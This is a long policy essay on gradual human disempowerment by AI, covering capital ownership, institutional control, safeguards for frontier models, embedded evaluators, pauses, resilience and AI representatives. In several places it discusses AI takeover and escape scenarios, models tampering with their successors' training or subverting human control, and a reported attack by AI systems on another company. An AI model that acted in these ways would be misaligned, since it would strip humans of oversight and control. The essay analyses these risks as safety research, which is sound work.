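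*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a related prediction that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone will earn the same rate of return and existing differences in wealth will become permanent. If all fortunes grow a hundredfold, someone with $10,000 ends up with $1 million and someone with $10 billion ends up with $1 trillion. The second person still has a million times as much as the first, and neither can change that ratio by working. *Dos Capital* challenges the assumption behind such predictions that people would still own the capital when AI does everything with it.

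### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been in an ideal position, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best.

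One reason was that the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, railways and mines. Landowners could in principle have bought a share of everything new, but most of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits. Anyone who wants to own a share of every start-up today faces the same problem. The author, replying on Kulveit's behalf, added that most people in the US and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant objected that such limits on investing would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and would therefore favour the few people allowed to invest.

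Landowners also could no longer capture the gains. Suppose a field yields £100 a year beyond what its tenant needs to live. The landlord knows this and can charge nearly all of it as rent. A factory on the same field might earn £1,000, but a landlord who knows only farming may ask for £150, which leaves the industrialist with £850 to invest in another factory. Millidge expects investors to have the same trouble judging what an AI-run business is worth.

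Over time, such leaks dilute the original owners' share. Suppose AI systems can own capital, the economy doubles repeatedly, and a fraction *ℓ* of the return on human-owned capital ends up with AI each time. If people start with everything, their share after *n* doublings is

(1 − *ℓ*/2)^*n*.

Millidge warns that a leak of only 1% would eventually be enough to disempower people, but it would take a very long time. After eight doublings, people would still own 96% of an economy 256 times its original size. At a leak of 50%, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens in practice, they would own only 10% but be almost 26 times as rich as when they started. This is relative disempowerment in its mildest form. Millidge expects something like this, with living standards rising over decades or even centuries while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

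The historical comparison has two problems. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. The more serious problem is that the landowners lost their position to other people. Industrialists could own factories, sign contracts and stand for parliament, but AI systems can take over human wealth only if the law lets them own property or if the nominal owners of that wealth stop controlling it. Until then, the same leaks would move wealth from old human owners to new ones, which is consistent with Davidson's prediction of concentrated power.

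Millidge's last reason, that shareholders have limited control over managers, is therefore the most important for AI. AI managers would know more than human ones and act faster, so people might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. Whether this happens depends heavily on how well the managers' aims match the owners'. One reader compared strongly aligned AI to an industrial revolution in which landowners had a share of all industrialists and workers, and that share was devoted to making the landowners richer.

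### Ownership in name only

Kulveit's reply to Davidson makes a similar distinction between title and power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its predecessors collected, but today's king has almost no say over the taxes or their use. Machines might likewise collect income in humanity's name that no human controls.

Another participant thought the example supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, Parliament's allies overthrew James II, and revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to these three. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI taking some countries by force and the rest surrendering peacefully, which is much closer to older stories of AI takeover. This is a good objection, because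 although the British monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power, it is poor evidence that power can be lost without anybody noticing or fighting.

Kulveit also thinks Davidson treats culture too much as something people buy. In Davidson's view, people with money will pay for culture that helps them flourish, and others will imitate those who visibly do well. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want. He points to anonymous social media accounts that influence American politics and even some billionaires, though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have hardly any money. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and those companies compete for attention whether or not the clickbait does readers any good.

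A more hopeful argument in the same discussion uses the example of Voltaire. The court of Louis XVI read him although he was hostile to it, perhaps because no equally witty writer took its side. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Groups that favour human control might then produce material as engaging as everyone else's, even if they paid for only 1% of the AI systems that write, and readers who preferred their message could choose it. This is plausible for entertainment and political comment, but less so for a child's AI companion or a search assistant, where people mostly accept whatever the product offers instead of comparing rival messages.

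### Why the powerful might lose control too

Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would all lose power. They would have excellent advisers and strong reasons to keep control, and they would be few enough to negotiate with each other. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions in the way this assumes. He argues that a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them, and he expects a government's AI systems to follow the interests of the state as a whole. Systems loyal to the president personally would amount to a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, and whether a state's goals don't include protecting its people.

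Another of the paper's authors suggested a more ordinary route. Leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it likes. Anyone who refused would have fewer resources in the meantime, so even far-sighted leaders would feel pressure to accept. Davidson himself tried to make the strongest case for this kind of outcome. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and ideologies that justify whatever people are already doing. People who want to compete eventually have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and keep over 99% of the value for the systems' own purposes. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale unlikely. The story also assumes AI that is somewhat misaligned but does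 not seek power. Whether well-aligned AI would remove the danger is a separate dispute.

The case for most people losing influence is therefore stronger than the case for everyone losing it. It doesn't depend on AI owning anything or on leaders being foolish. The first outcome could also lead to the second, because a country run by a few people and their machines has fewer people able to stop those machines. One of the paper's authors is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make an AI takeover more likely, but grants that the paper doesn't explain this connection in much detail.

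### Resistance and its timing

Jedlička supports the objection about missing opposition with examples of organised resistance to new machines. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects results to differ by place, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls both its economy and public debate more tightly.

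Suppose that in the model above, every 10 points of lost influence provoke resistance that wins back 3. With *k* at 0.8, the final loss in each system then falls from 50 points to 20. Moderate resistance could make a large difference, and Jedlička is right that a forecast should include it.

But resistance can also provoke opposition. Jedlička describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and savings depend on AI companies and who defend those companies against "anti-AI radicals". The direct effects of the machine-breaking were also often short-lived. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

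Much of people's power to resist comes from being needed, so it matters when they act. Drivers can stop a city's deliveries by striking today, but not once the trucks drive themselves. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, assume that AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution. If so, an uprising would be much less likely to succeed after governments had automated their police than before. Davidson favours leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem is easier to see, when researchers will understand it better and have better AI to help them. That is sensible for technical questions, but by the time people understand the problem well, they may have little power left to act on it.

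### Serving people who are no longer needed

A strategy for this danger has to keep institutions serving people even after the institutions no longer need them. Preserving jobs can delay the danger, but it does not meet this requirement unless the jobs remain necessary. Making each AI product safe does not meet it either if a ministry can use safe products to replace everyone who might have objected to its policies.

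Societies already support some people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, because these people have votes and legal rights and because others care about them. This is good evidence that usefulness isn't the only reason institutions treat people well. However, the voters, judges and relatives who uphold these arrangements mostly belong to families and professions that the economy still needs. A strategy would have to make the arrangements work when the economy no longer needed any family or profession.

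One practical test of any proposed safeguard is to ask who would enforce it and what they would lose by stopping. A right to an income gives little protection if only the government can enforce it and the government wants to cut the payments. It gives more protection if independent courts can order the payments and citizens can replace a government that ignores the courts, provided that the police and the army, automated or not, would obey the courts over the government.

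## What safeguards for frontier models still do, and what resilience adds

AI companies enforce most of the safeguards on frontier models themselves, and stopping would often save them time and money. Researchers also designed these safeguards for a single powerful system. To different degrees, the safeguards rely on an identifiable system to test, a developer responsible for it, a particular moment before which people can act, and a danger that ends when the system is shut down. Each safeguard becomes less effective when many actors have powerful AI, but it rarely becomes useless, mainly because thousands of products run on a handful of models.

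### A few models under many products

Because many products share a few models, regulators have few developers to question, and one correction by a developer can reach many products. The developer can also see patterns that its customers can't, such as the same odd request arriving once at each of 300 companies.

This control covers only models that run on a developer's own servers, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model to be three to six months behind the frontier. Control over the leading closed models therefore delays access to similar capabilities by only months, though that delay may still be worthwhile.

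Control at this point also creates dangers. A faulty update could reach every product at once, though a developer can reduce that risk by sending updates to 1% of customers first. A developer, or a government able to coerce one, could use the same access to bias thousands of products in its own favour. The developer also sees requests but not their consequences, so a ministry that replaced its officials with a model could look like any other customer.

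### Training and testing

Alignment training suits this arrangement well because whatever a developer trains into a model goes into every copy. It may even improve how groups behave. A model that resists bad examples, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, could make many teams safer at once.

Training protects third parties less, since a pricing program perfectly aligned with its owner still raises prices for the owner's customers. A developer could train its models to refuse requests that benefit the user but harm third parties, but a rival could then sell a more obedient model. Users can also undo much of this training in an open-weight model.

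Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model can break into a simulated company network. When a single system is decisive, the test works as a gate, and the developer keeps any model that shows the capability inside the laboratory. If other developers are a few months behind, withholding one model only delays the danger, but the test result is still useful as a forecast. If the best closed model can break into well-defended networks today, hospitals and banks should expect attackers with open-weight models to do the same within about half a year. They can prepare only if someone tells them, so publishing the results becomes more important as capability spreads.

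Tests of single models miss abilities that appear only in groups of models, and tests just before release can come too late even for one model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that pre-release tests could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

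Evaluators can deal with the timing problem by testing every few months, so that nobody has to know in advance when the dangerous moment will come. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a four-week window. Evaluators could examine groups of agents at the same intervals.

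### Company promises and the people who check them

In a safety framework, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to have specific protections in place before it trains or releases such a model. This works best when there is a clear threshold, one responsible company and enough time to act.

The company also usually judges whether it has kept its promises. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of its models automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected the public version to change as a result. Outside review can therefore improve a framework, but it can't add a risk the framework leaves out. Most thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so a company could respect all of them while its models replaced most of a government's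 staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting outsiders check its work from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

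OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a limited job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

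The terms are stricter than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused.

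These events are a small test of the "Race to the Top" theory that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In this theory, a company adopts a good practice, recruits tell its rivals that they chose the company for that reason, and the rivals copy the practice. OpenAI did copy embedded assessment within weeks, though no law required it, but in a weaker form, so competition can apparently weaken a safeguard while spreading it.

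METR has already published one assessment from inside Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Although it is better than having to trust Anthropic, readers still have to trust METR on the central point.

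Embedded assessors can watch a model throughout its training and internal use, not just at release. They can also check whether the company's monitors and procedures work. But they can't see from inside a laboratory how a bank or ministry combines agents from several companies. Placing assessors with the largest users of AI would probably reduce diffuse risks more than adding another team at a laboratory.

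The assessors also need secure funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what assessors may see or how they report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge but also a reason not to alarm its clients. A law could make access compulsory and fund assessors through a levy on developers, so that developers could not end the arrangement or choose a more lenient assessor.

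### Thresholds based on computing power

Legislators need some way to decide which models deserve this much scrutiny. Many have chosen the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

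training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. One with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24, just under it.

Developers of models above the threshold must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many European products are built on a few models, and these duties make the developers of those models answerable for them. The original developer usually keeps the duties even after another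 company adapts the model, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as a new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers that come from the most capable models and can spread through the products built on them, which is different from how financial regulators use the term. If a network consists of 50 specialist models, each trained with 10^24 operations, its training took 5 × 10^25 operations in total, but no single model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25. Training also becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The threshold also doesn't depend on how widely people use a model, so it is the same for a model with one customer as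 for a model with a million.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but also many harmless models. The Act already provides a better remedy by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its number of business users in the EU. How widely a model is used is a better guide than training computation to how much damage a shared flaw could do. The duties would also have to change, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show how many hospitals would stop working without the model.

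### Waiting periods and pauses

A pause is the most direct way to gain time. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a US law to slow the most dangerous part of the process. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the release and internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

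The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race this close (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

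The effects are probably smaller than one would expect from the numbers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

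A waiting period of a few months is short for institutions that can take years to pass a law. It also applies to only a few laboratories, leaving everyone else free to deploy existing models. Even if all frontier training stopped tomorrow, a diffuse transformation could continue as companies spent years replacing staff with today's models. But stopping would limit how far the transformation could go before people had to decide whether to continue, and if the wait were compulsory, laboratories would not have to worry that their rivals were not waiting.

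Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States can't undertake alone without losing its much shorter lead over China. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average. Two 90-day waits would use up most of it if each delayed progress by the full 90 days, though the delays would probably be shorter, since people and older models could keep working. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

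In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different objection, that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The objection applies strongly to the 14-day wait, which Anthropic can shorten whenever it likes, but less to the proposed law, under which a government agency could lengthen the wait.

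Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports this passage. Such liability gives developers a good reason to fix faulty products, but it would do little for people harmed by an interaction in which every company took reasonable care.

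### Absorbing harm instead of restricting access

Restricting access is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm, recover and adapt when prevention fails. If an AI model can help design a virus, a government can restrict access by keeping the model off the market. The government can also build resilience with better ventilation, tests that detect outbreaks early and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These measures would help whichever model the attacker used, and even if the virus were natural. Resilience therefore doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions, although it can't prevent the first harm.

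In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out a way to find measures that add resilience. They trace a harm through a chain in which someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the first damage occurs, and wider effects follow. Restrictions act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the resulting harm. People can avoid harmful uses, for instance by making them illegal, defend against those that still occur, and remedy the damage afterwards.

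The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000, for a total loss of $1 million. If police deter half the attempts, banks block half of those that would have succeeded, and insurers recover half the remaining money, the loss falls to $125,000. But if better AI then increases the number of attempts tenfold, the loss rises to $1.25 million, more than at the start. A society therefore has to keep finding new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, and how quickly it does this matters as much as how good any one defence is.

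In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because companies must redesign their work to benefit from a new technology and people are cautious where mistakes can kill. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because this is hard to enforce once many groups can train models and it concentrates power. It also makes society fragile, because everyone then relies on those companies never making a serious mistake.

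Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords, shows why a model is often the wrong place for a defence. The same persuasive email may be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so the model that writes it has no way to distinguish the two. An email provider can see that the sender is unknown, that the link leads to a false login page and that 50,000 people received the same message. This argument holds even if AI spreads much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their confidence that adaptation can provide most of the protection depends more on their timetable, because it gives defenders decades to respond, and they may have only a few years if AI spreads faster.

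Resilience directly addresses Kasirzadeh's fear that small disruptions will wear down society's ability to recover. It helps less with gradual disempowerment, which may involve no disruption to recover from. For example, a fully automated ministry that keeps working through strikes, protests and power cuts is very resilient, but that also makes it harder for citizens to change what it does.

### Harms that leave no time to adapt

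Some harms may grow faster than any response. Suppose an engineered virus infects 100 people before anyone notices it, and total infections double every three days. If nothing slowed its spread, it would infect 6.7 billion people in 78 days, after 26 doublings. The first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid one another and become immune, but 78 days is so much shorter than 11 months that most of the defence would have to exist before the attack.

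Harms can also be too large to recover from. A city that loses power in an attack usually recovers with engineers and generators from elsewhere, but it couldn't get them if the attack had hit every city. Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity can't learn to avoid extinction by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first error.

Advocates of resilience can accept much of this. Stockpiles, ventilation and spare generators work without a fast response if someone pays for them in advance. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggests using the months before an ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" to prepare defences. Restricting access is then worth doing even though it will eventually fail, provided defenders use the time well.

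### Software flaws as a test case

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in critical software. It was close to a real trial of an adaptation buffer. The technology for finding flaws was ready. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

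Repair was much slower. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 were fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 and 217, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 recorded fixes. Maintainers, the people who look after the software, can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about, so Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the fairer comparison. Besides the 217 flaws marked as fixed, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so about 4% of the combined total had been fixed.

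People have to check each finding before anyone can repair it. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It then offered projects an optional scanning service, which VulnCheck criticises for passing the checking on to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic also widened access to its flaw-finding models in October, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repair the bottleneck. If AI found 200 real flaws a day and maintainers could fix 20, the backlog would grow by 180 a day, and a better flaw-finder would make it grow faster.

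The ledger probably understates the repairs. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic's figures had also improved by the end of November, when 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%, had a confirmed fix (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Repairs may have sped up, or earlier ones may have been recorded late.

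The 18,000 issues in that headline were in Anthropic's own systems. Many may have been minor, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But Anthropic could order its own staff to fix them, and it moved people to security work while its next model was on hold. Open-source maintainers, by contrast, are often volunteers. How quickly a society adapts may depend less on how good its AI is than on whether someone has the authority and money to act.

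So far, attackers have continued to exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, even as the number of flaws has grown. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026, citing VulnCheck, that the year's total had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, while the share exploited stayed near 1.4%. Of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited only two. If defenders could predict which flaws attackers would choose, they would need to repair only a small fraction quickly.

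Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 700 to 1,400. The share could also rise. Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because turning one into a working attack takes skilled labour, which AI is making cheaper. From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws. Such deadlines usually push maintainers to work faster, but attackers also learn of any flaw still unrepaired when the period ends.

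The buffer was short. If open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months in cybersecurity, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, anyone could have had abilities like the April model's by some time between August and November 2026. At the start of November, maintainers had recorded fixes for about one in 23 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them or marked as fixed. A longer buffer would have helped, but paying more people to check and repair software might have helped sooner.

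Software is also easier to repair than most institutions. Programmers can usually agree on whether a flaw is real, one patch can protect millions of users, and a breach rarely destroys the means of fixing it. If a tax office gradually stops responding to citizens, people may disagree for years about whether anything is wrong. By the time they agree, the officials who knew how to run the office without AI may have left.

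## Whether an aligned AI for each person would be enough

Some researchers think that giving each person an AI representative would remove most of the danger in a diffuse transformation. They start from single-single alignment, which means making one AI system do what one person or organisation wants. An AI representative is a system aligned to one person that advises them and acts for their interests. For example, a citizen with a good representative might notice long before the public did that the tax office had stopped responding to people.

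Some argue that a diffuse transformation is not an existential danger if developers solve single-single alignment and people have good AI advisers while they still hold power. They accept that the outcome could still be unpleasant. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that all humans would lose power but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much more of it than everyone else.

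An aligned AI may be enough to keep some humans in control if the people who run companies and governments ask it what will happen to them and act on the answer. Greenblatt thinks ordinary people would also keep their influence only if every person had a representative that could compete with everyone else's. Evidence that most people would lose influence is therefore not necessarily evidence that all humans would lose control.

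The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit told Davidson that gradual disempowerment could happen even if each AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that it wouldn't happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a person and an AI have different values, delegating every decision is wise only if the difference is almost zero, even when the AI is rational and easy to understand. People could delegate less, for example by letting an AI negotiate their rent but not choose their vote, though they might then fall behind people who delegated everything.

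Davidson expects decent alignment to improve quickly, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on it, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were too misaligned to help, he thinks the main danger would probably be AI that seeks power.

### What the advisers would do

An adviser's first job would be to warn its user. Greenblatt wants advisers to notice when shareholders are about to lose control of a company, or when voters are about to lose control of a democracy. Davidson makes the same point about heads of government and chief executives, who could ask a truthful AI whether their plans would leave them powerless. When a reader asked why leaders so often choose bad advisers today, Davidson replied that leaders might well miss warnings that the future will be much worse than it could have been, but are less likely to miss warnings that everyone will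 die.

Advisers would also invest people's wealth. Suppose people control 99% of the world's wealth, and AI systems with their own aims control 1%. If people form 99 groups of equal wealth, and each group's AI invests as well as the systems with their own aims, each group should do as well as those systems on average, and people should keep 99%. This argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption.

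Finally, advisers could help people reach agreements. Davidson expects the leaders of the main AI powers to deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the earlier example of two companies, suppose the payoffs are yearly, and one breach ends the cooperation for good. A board that breaks an agreement to keep meeting its AI then gains 2 this year (12 instead of 10) and loses 4 in every later year (6 instead of 10). If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, keeping the agreement pays when

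4 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 1/3.

Most boards care more about next year than that. But each board must also be able to see a breach, and neither can be in a position to win permanently within the year. Davidson himself describes how the first condition might fail. To confirm that another country's AI will keep its promises, one country's AI would have to inspect the other AI's code and training data. The second country might refuse because it can't verify that the inspecting AI won't pass on its secrets.

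*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI representatives could also speak for people in lawmaking that those people lack the capacity to follow, so that laws would match what people want more closely than occasional elections allow. It does not recommend that AI replace human participation altogether.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that representatives help people bargain. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained with help from an AI that gave advice, commented on their plans or acted for them. People liked the adviser best but gained most when the AI acted for them, so those who prefer to make their own decisions may gain less.

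### Competing to align the same model

Few people could train an AI representative themselves, so Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let outsiders customise their models and try to align them differently. Much of this would involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. Outsiders would have enough access to set their own training objectives and attach probes, small programs that read a model's internal states.

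Either inspectors would check that the company provided this access honestly, or the company would have to give the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) to secure third parties that would provide the access instead. Many firms could then compete to offer the version that serves its user best. A tenants' association, for example, might pay one firm to turn a leading model into an adviser for renters. If the adviser seemed to favour landlords, the association could switch firms and keep the same model.

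Greenblatt compares this to rules that separate a telephone network from the companies that sell services on it. The AI company would still earn money whenever someone used its model, and the weights would stay secret, which makes the proposal less dangerous than open release and perhaps easier to pass. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so someone would have to block uses such as designing biological weapons. Greenblatt would keep those restrictions narrow and stop companies from using their terms of service to control customers, because a company that can ban anyone can decide who has a representative.

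A commenter objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning access changes neither. Another commenter replied that competing fine-tuners might capture some of the profits. Greenblatt's separate proposal that companies release models more often would help narrow the gap between their models and the public's.

How far a representative should obey its user is a harder question. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who worry about gradual disempowerment could reasonably fear that letting AI systems and their developers override users would concentrate power. But some users want to hurt others. One commenter on Greenblatt's proposal estimated that 2–4% of people are sociopathic and predicted that representatives loyal only to their users would soon be in conflict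 unless society had a way to reach consensus.

### When companies and states have representatives too

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that personal AI representatives would help a little but not solve the problem. He supposes, for illustration, that individual humans now hold 60% of the world's agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals effectively), and corporations and states 20% each. Everyone then gets a personal AI, and Kulveit asks whether corporations and states get AI as well.

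Anyone who assumes that large organisations would go without such AI has to explain why, since they have the most money to spend on it. If they do have it, they can afford much more capable systems than most people can. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a company's best model running on far more computing power.

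He also thinks AI suits corporations better than individuals. A company has to spread its thinking across many people, who misunderstand one another and lose information, whereas a human brain is already well suited to being an individual. AI could remove much of the company's handicap. Even if every AI were equally capable, a company's systems could share information and work towards one goal, while personal AIs would have to reconcile the different wishes of their users.

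Kulveit concludes that people's relative agency could keep falling while their personal tools improve. He gives no figures for this, but suppose AI multiplies the agency of individuals by *a* and that of corporations and states by *b*. The individuals' share is then

60*a* / (60*a* + 40*b*).

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 10, everyone becomes three times as capable, but the individuals' share falls from 60% to 31%. Their share falls below half whenever *b* is more than 1.5 times *a*.

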